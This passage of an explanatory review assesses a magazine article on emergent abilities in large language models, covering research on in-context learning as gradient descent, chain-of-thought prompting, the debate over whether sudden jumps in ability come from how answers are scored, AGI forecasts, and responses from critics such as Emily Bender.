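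Musser is therefore right that nobody programmed the procedure into these networks. But the researchers did train them specifically to solve regression problems from examples, whereas an LLM picks up the ability while learning to predict ordinary text. Most of the experiments used networks made only of attention layers, although some added the other components of a normal transformer and handled curved relationships as well as straight lines.

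Musser presents this as a finding about all in-context learning, which is close to the paper's title and to its hypothesis about transformers in general. The paper's results are much narrower, and Musser leaves out von Oswald and colleagues' caution that they expected these results "to only explain a limited part of a complex process".

### Tests on pretrained models

Two groups soon looked for gradient descent in real language models and found little sign of it. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) first examined the weights that the proof requires. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the weights that produce the keys and queries would have to be zero, but far fewer of LLaMA's actual weights are. The proof also relies on a scaling factor, η/N, that depends on the number of examples, and it does not explain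 how a model would adjust this factor from one prompt to the next.

Their other argument is about the order of the examples. In the worked example, swapping the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) doesn't change the sum, but rearranging the examples in a prompt often changes a real LLM's answer. Shen and colleagues confirmed this with LLaMA-7B, which was also more sensitive to order than versions of gradient descent that process examples in small batches.

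The researchers then gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples of tasks such as sorting news stories by topic. They either put the examples in the prompt or used them to update the model's weights by gradient descent. The two methods favoured different words in the output, and this difference was larger than the one between two prompts with the same examples in a different order. The prompt usually worked better. With gradient descent, the model sorted 42% of news stories correctly after eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%.

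This is strong evidence against the idea that a prompt has the same effect as retraining the whole model. It is weaker evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' proposal that a network fits a much smaller model hidden in its activations. Shen and colleagues tried to test this proposal by updating only selected parts of LLaMA, but they could not try every possible part and concluded that the question was still open.

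In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) examined another paper's report that examples in a prompt change a GPT-style model's activations in much the same way as retraining does. They repeated the comparison with untrained networks, which could not learn from a prompt. On one measure of similarity, the untrained networks scored at least as high as the trained ones on four of five tasks, though on another measure the trained networks did better on three of the five. Similarity scores like these are poor evidence that models learn from prompts by gradient descent.

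Deutch and colleagues also point out that when a model processes a prompt, each layer depends only on the layers before it, whereas in ordinary gradient descent the correction to each layer also depends on the layers after it. A modified procedure without this dependence on later layers resembled in-context learning more closely, though the scores were still low. They note that the problem seldom arises in the small regression networks, because the hidden model is so simple.

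Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) partly answered the complaint about unrealistic networks in *Softmax > Linear*. They restored the step that von Oswald and colleagues had left out, and replaced regression with sorting points into classes, which is closer to choosing a next word. They found that attention still carried out a form of gradient descent, one that gives more influence to examples resembling the new input. Their networks had a single layer and learned only this artificial task, so they were still much simpler than an LLM.

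According to Ott's *Context Collapse* (2025), gradient descent is one of two main theories of in-context learning. The other is Bayesian inference, in which the model has already learned many tasks in training and uses the examples to work out which one the user wants. Given (1, 2), (2, 4) and then 3, such a model would recognise doubling and answer 6 without fitting a function to the pairs. This theory is consistent with a 2022 finding that the format of the examples often matters more than whether their answers are correct. A model that was fitting the examples should do badly when the answers are wrong.

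Researchers have also identified "induction heads", attention heads that copy a pattern from earlier in the text. An LLM may well use all of these methods, depending on the task. At present, the Bayesian account seems to fit familiar language tasks better, while gradient descent seems to better fit numerical problems like the ones in these experiments.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, improves results on problems with several steps. Ott mentions that it gave PaLM, a Google model, the best results at the time on a set of school mathematics problems. Gradient descent on examples cannot explain why the instruction "Think step by step" helps on its own, because it contains no examples to fit. Shen and colleagues also make this point.

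A simpler explanation is that written steps serve as the memory the model lacks. Everything a model writes becomes part of the text it processes next, so each new step can start from the results of the last one. In the Fibonacci problem, a model that writes out every sum only has to do one addition at a time.

Since 2024, AI companies have built this habit into so-called reasoning models, which write out their steps at length before answering, even without a special prompt. The models do this because their developers rewarded them during training for steps that led to correct answers. But the text a model relies on can get worse as the model adds to it, a weakness Ott calls "context collapse." For example, a wrong digit in the 20th Fibonacci sum stays in the text and makes the remaining 61 sums wrong unless the model notices and corrects it.

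## What did it imply about larger models, and how was it received?

Musser's article suggests, mainly through remarks by two researchers at large technology companies, that larger models will keep surprising the people who build them. It contains no data on how abilities change with size, and it does not mention that researchers were already debating whether abilities really appear suddenly as models grow.

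### Two meanings of "emergent"

On the magazine's podcast with Bushwick, Musser says "emergence" has more than one meaning. It can refer to abilities that models gain "just because they're so ginormous", but he uses it for things that models "weren't really trained to do".

Defining emergence by model size was already common among researchers. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, and said that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models' results.

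An ability can be emergent in either sense without the other. Nobody trained the Othello network to represent a board, but the evidence that it does so didn't come from comparing networks of different sizes. But one of Wei and colleagues' examples is a skill that researchers trained for directly, writing out the intermediate steps of eight-digit additions. The training helped only models with at least about 40 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

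One study that Musser cites, by Patel and Pavlick, includes a result about model size that he leaves out. He reports their test of colours, but they also tested whether models could learn directions, such as north and east, in a grid made of text. Wei and colleagues used the directions test as one of their main examples because only the largest version of GPT-3 did better than chance.

### What Bubeck and Agüera y Arcas said

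Bubeck suggests in *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* that more varied training text leads a model to learn more general rules, and that this may explain the "huge jump" in what models can do. Researchers could test this by training models of the same size on less and more varied text. The charts in Wei and colleagues' paper cannot show whether he is right, because they show computing power and number of parameters. The paper leaves out the amount of training data because many developers used the same number of examples for every size of model.

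Bubeck's reasoning also has a gap, because a model could match varied data piece by piece, with a very large number of narrow rules, and never find a general one. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) make a similar point in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They argue that the more information language already contains about the world, the less surprising it is when a model trained on language reproduces it.

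Agüera y Arcas thinks existing models have latent abilities that nobody has found yet, and Musser likewise says in the podcast that nobody has fully catalogued what these models can do. Agüera y Arcas adds that whenever researchers test for a new ability they can measure, they find it. That was not literally true of the models of 2022. Wei and colleagues mention that even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models scored no better than chance on dozens of the more than 200 tests in BIG-Bench. PaLM was Google's own model, though Agüera y Arcas may have had newer ones in mind.

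His optimism is better supported by results on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single example, GPT-3 scored no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training task might be the reason. Google then got above-chance results from a PaLM model about three times the size, without the major changes GPT-3's developers had proposed. But here the ability appeared in a larger model, which is different from finding an undiscovered ability in an existing one.

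### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

The jumps that Wei and colleagues collected look dramatic. On a set of exams in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. For three-digit addition, Krakauer and colleagues give figures of 1% correct for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

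Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo offered a simpler explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which they posted shortly before Musser's article came out. They argued that new abilities often seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument by noting that accuracy and exact-match scores jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

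Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole number right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Digits right, on average | Whole answer right | Error on the whole answer, −ln(p¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (guessing) | 1 | almost never | 23.0 |
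| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% | 0.1 |

Between the first two rows, the model goes from guessing to getting half the digits right, but the score for whole answers barely moves. Most of the later gain in that score comes from a much smaller improvement per digit. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) states the argument generally as xⁿ and adds that having few data points makes the effect look stronger. Developers train only a few sizes of model, so a steep part of the curve can fall between two points and look like a jump.

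The addition scores fit this explanation quite well. If every answer had three digits and the errors were independent, whole-answer scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to single-digit scores of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The middle model has only about twice as many parameters as the smallest, while the largest has more than 13 times as many as the middle one. Given those differences in size, the single-digit scores show no sudden jump.

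Wei and colleagues had considered the objection a year earlier. They agreed that exact-match scoring can make gradual progress look like a jump, and they found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the models' error was falling while their scores stayed near chance. But they called the scoring "at best an incomplete explanation", because they also saw jumps on classification tests, where a model picks one answer from a list and doesn't have to get a long string of digits right.

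Their reply is a good answer to the ten-digit example, but it does not rule out every effect of scoring. Multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.24 and a wrong one 0.26 fails the question, but it would pass if the two figures were swapped. When many questions are near that threshold, a small improvement in the probabilities can raise the score a lot.

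Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, objected that smooth measures can mislead too. The Brier score, for example, adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives the options and the correct values (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. On questions with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option averages 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, but neither model uses the question. The Brier score can therefore improve smoothly without any improvement in the ability the test is meant to measure.

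Du and colleagues also compared models by their error on ordinary text instead of their size. Performance on some tasks stayed at chance until this error fell below a certain level and then improved, even on continuous measures. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their proposal to define emergence by that level of error. This would make new abilities partly predictable, since the error falls quite regularly as developers add computing power. But developers would still learn each ability's threshold only after some model had crossed it.

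A 2024 paper by Sheng Lu and colleagues offers another explanation, closer to Musser's subject. The paper, which both *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* and Krakauer and colleagues discuss, attributes many of the supposed new abilities to in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. On this account, larger models get better at using the examples in a prompt, and that one improvement appears as many separate new skills.

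By November 2026 the dispute was still unresolved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures, and inside networks during a single training run. It remains unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in how the network works.

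Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, ask whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail test but improves steadily on a finer one. The answer depends on what one wants to know. For someone who needs a correct ten-digit number, a model that is right 90% of the time is far more useful than one that is right 0.1% of the time, even if accuracy on each digit improved steadily between the two. A developer who wants warning of the change should track accuracy on individual digits.

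### What Mitchell later wrote about emergence

Melanie Mitchell, who tells Musser that LLMs have challenged her views, co-wrote *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer et al.). She and her co-authors identify three kinds of claim about emergence: sudden gains in ability as models grow, abilities that nobody trained for, and internal world models. Musser relies on the last two. The paper finds the evidence provocative but incomplete for all three, and most provocative for world models.

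Krakauer and colleagues take their standard for emergence from the study of complex systems. An engineer can predict how water flows from its pressure and volume, without tracking individual molecules. They would speak of emergence in an LLM only if researchers found a similar summary inside the network, one that explains its behaviour without listing every weight and activation. Surprise or sudden improvement is not enough. They point out that a computer program may do nothing useful until someone writes its last loop, but nobody would call the finished program emergent.

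The Othello board is a good candidate under this standard, because a description of 64 squares predicts much of what a large set of activations does. Krakauer and colleagues accept it as a possible example but say the evidence that the board causes the network's predictions is weak. That seems too harsh, since two groups altered the board and the network's predictions changed to match. Their other objection, that the network may rely on many local rules, is stronger.

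If Musser had used this definition, he would have had to drop the Fibonacci program as an example, because nobody looked inside GPT while it ran.

### AGI and secrecy

Goertzel said in a March 2023 talk that AGI is "probably not that far off". In the podcast, Musser agrees that some kind of AGI is "definitely in the foreseeable future". He mentions a researcher who expected something like it within five years, perhaps at the level of a dog or a rat. These forecasts are hard to check because people mean different things by AGI. Musser's standard in the article is the resourcefulness of animal brains, while Bushwick describes AGI as having human flexibility and capability.

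Musser does not think that LLMs alone will reach artificial general intelligence. He says they lack a stable identity and cannot keep learning as a college student does. He expects developers to "bolt on" the missing parts, such as symbolic reasoning and a sense of how objects fall or break, much as OpenAI was then adding plug-ins to ChatGPT. He was partly right. By late 2026, leading models could search the web and run code without a user telling them to, but developers had improved the models' reasoning largely by training them further rather than by attaching a separate module for logic.

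The five years end in 2028. As of late 2026, many more people than in 2023 expect machines to match human experts within a few years, but forecasters still disagree by more than a decade. Krakauer and colleagues would not accept expert performance alone as intelligence. They compare LLMs to calculators, which beat people at arithmetic without being intelligent, and reserve the word for solving many problems with a few transferable ideas. Higher test scores cannot settle the disagreement over whether such machines are intelligent, because it is about what intelligence means.

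Roberts predicted that companies would publish less and organise their research around products. Mitchell warned that this secrecy would make it harder to study the effects of AI on society. Roberts has been largely right about the strongest models. In late 2026, the leading companies still keep most details of their training private and have models they have not released.

The secrecy makes the article's central question harder to answer, because researchers need to know what was in a model's training data to show that it can do something it was not trained to do. *Brain in a Vat* argued in 2023 that without this information nobody could tell whether a model had learned a rule or remembered the answer, and Krakauer and colleagues made much the same complaint two years later. Outsiders have been able to do more with models whose weights are public, such as the LLaMA models that several of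 the later studies used. Some companies also publish research on their own models' internals. Krakauer and colleagues quote one such study by Anthropic, which found "massive complexity" behind even simple responses.

### How readers responded

The article drew little published response, mostly reposts and excerpts. The magazine's letters page carried the exchange about probes. getAbstract, which summarises books and articles, selected *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* for its library, but its page for the article has no summary. No named researcher seems to have written a detailed critique of the article. The scholars who argued about emergence were mainly answering one another's papers.

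The most interesting criticism came from the Mastodon user ceoln, who replied when bibliolater shared the article. ceoln liked the idea that a network may develop something like mental models to predict text, but called the phrase about doing things "they were not trained to do" utterly misleading. ceoln argued that LLMs are trained only to produce plausible continuations, so writing a bland thank-you letter is untrained "to exactly the same extent" as urging a reporter to leave his wife. bibliolater answered that public discussion of the technology was useful, but did not address ceoln's objection.

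ceoln is right that the initial training has a single goal. The objection also applies to the current text, which still says in its opening paragraph that some abilities go "far beyond what they were trained to do".

But "to exactly the same extent" goes too far. ChatGPT's developers did train it to answer requests, in a second round of training on dialogue. Even in the first round, a network practises some tasks far more than others. For example, every thank-you letter in the training text gives it practice at writing one. Musser's podcast example is further from that kind of practice. A researcher asked a model to draw a unicorn, so it had to combine what people write about unicorns with a programming language for graphics. The training text probably contained plenty of both, but few programs that draw unicorns. How untrained a model is for a task is a matter of degree, which a researcher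 can measure only by comparing the task with the training data.

The objection also does not undermine the Othello result. The researchers trained that network to predict the next move, so they did train it to make legal moves, but nothing in the training rewarded it for representing a board. Musser's phrase would have been more accurate if he had applied it to what networks represent instead of what they do.

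Emily Bender, whose phrase "stochastic parrot" Musser sets out to answer, has since explained it several times. In an October 2024 interview in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), she says that "stochastic" means the system repeats things "but not verbatim", which confirms that Musser reads the phrase more narrowly than she does. She also says that the verb "to parrot" would have been a better source for the metaphor than the bird, since real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives. Musser concedes something similar in his aside about Alex the parrot.

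Bender regards "stochastic parrots" as a plain description of language models and says it becomes an insult only when someone applies it to people. She argues that LLMs have only the form of language, whereas people always take in form and meaning together. Her *Media* page lists an IEEE Spectrum interview of 30 June 2026, headlined "Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on 'Stochastic Parrots'".

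Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the term "AI", which she says has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She argues that giving separate systems one name creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn flexibly. Musser's headline uses "AI" for both a small Othello network and ChatGPT, but both are transformers trained to predict what comes next, so they have more in common than most of the systems she lists.

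Scientific American published an essay by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna on 11 August 2023, between the online and print versions of Musser's article. It was called "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". There is no sign that Bender meant the essay or her later explanations as a reply to Musser.
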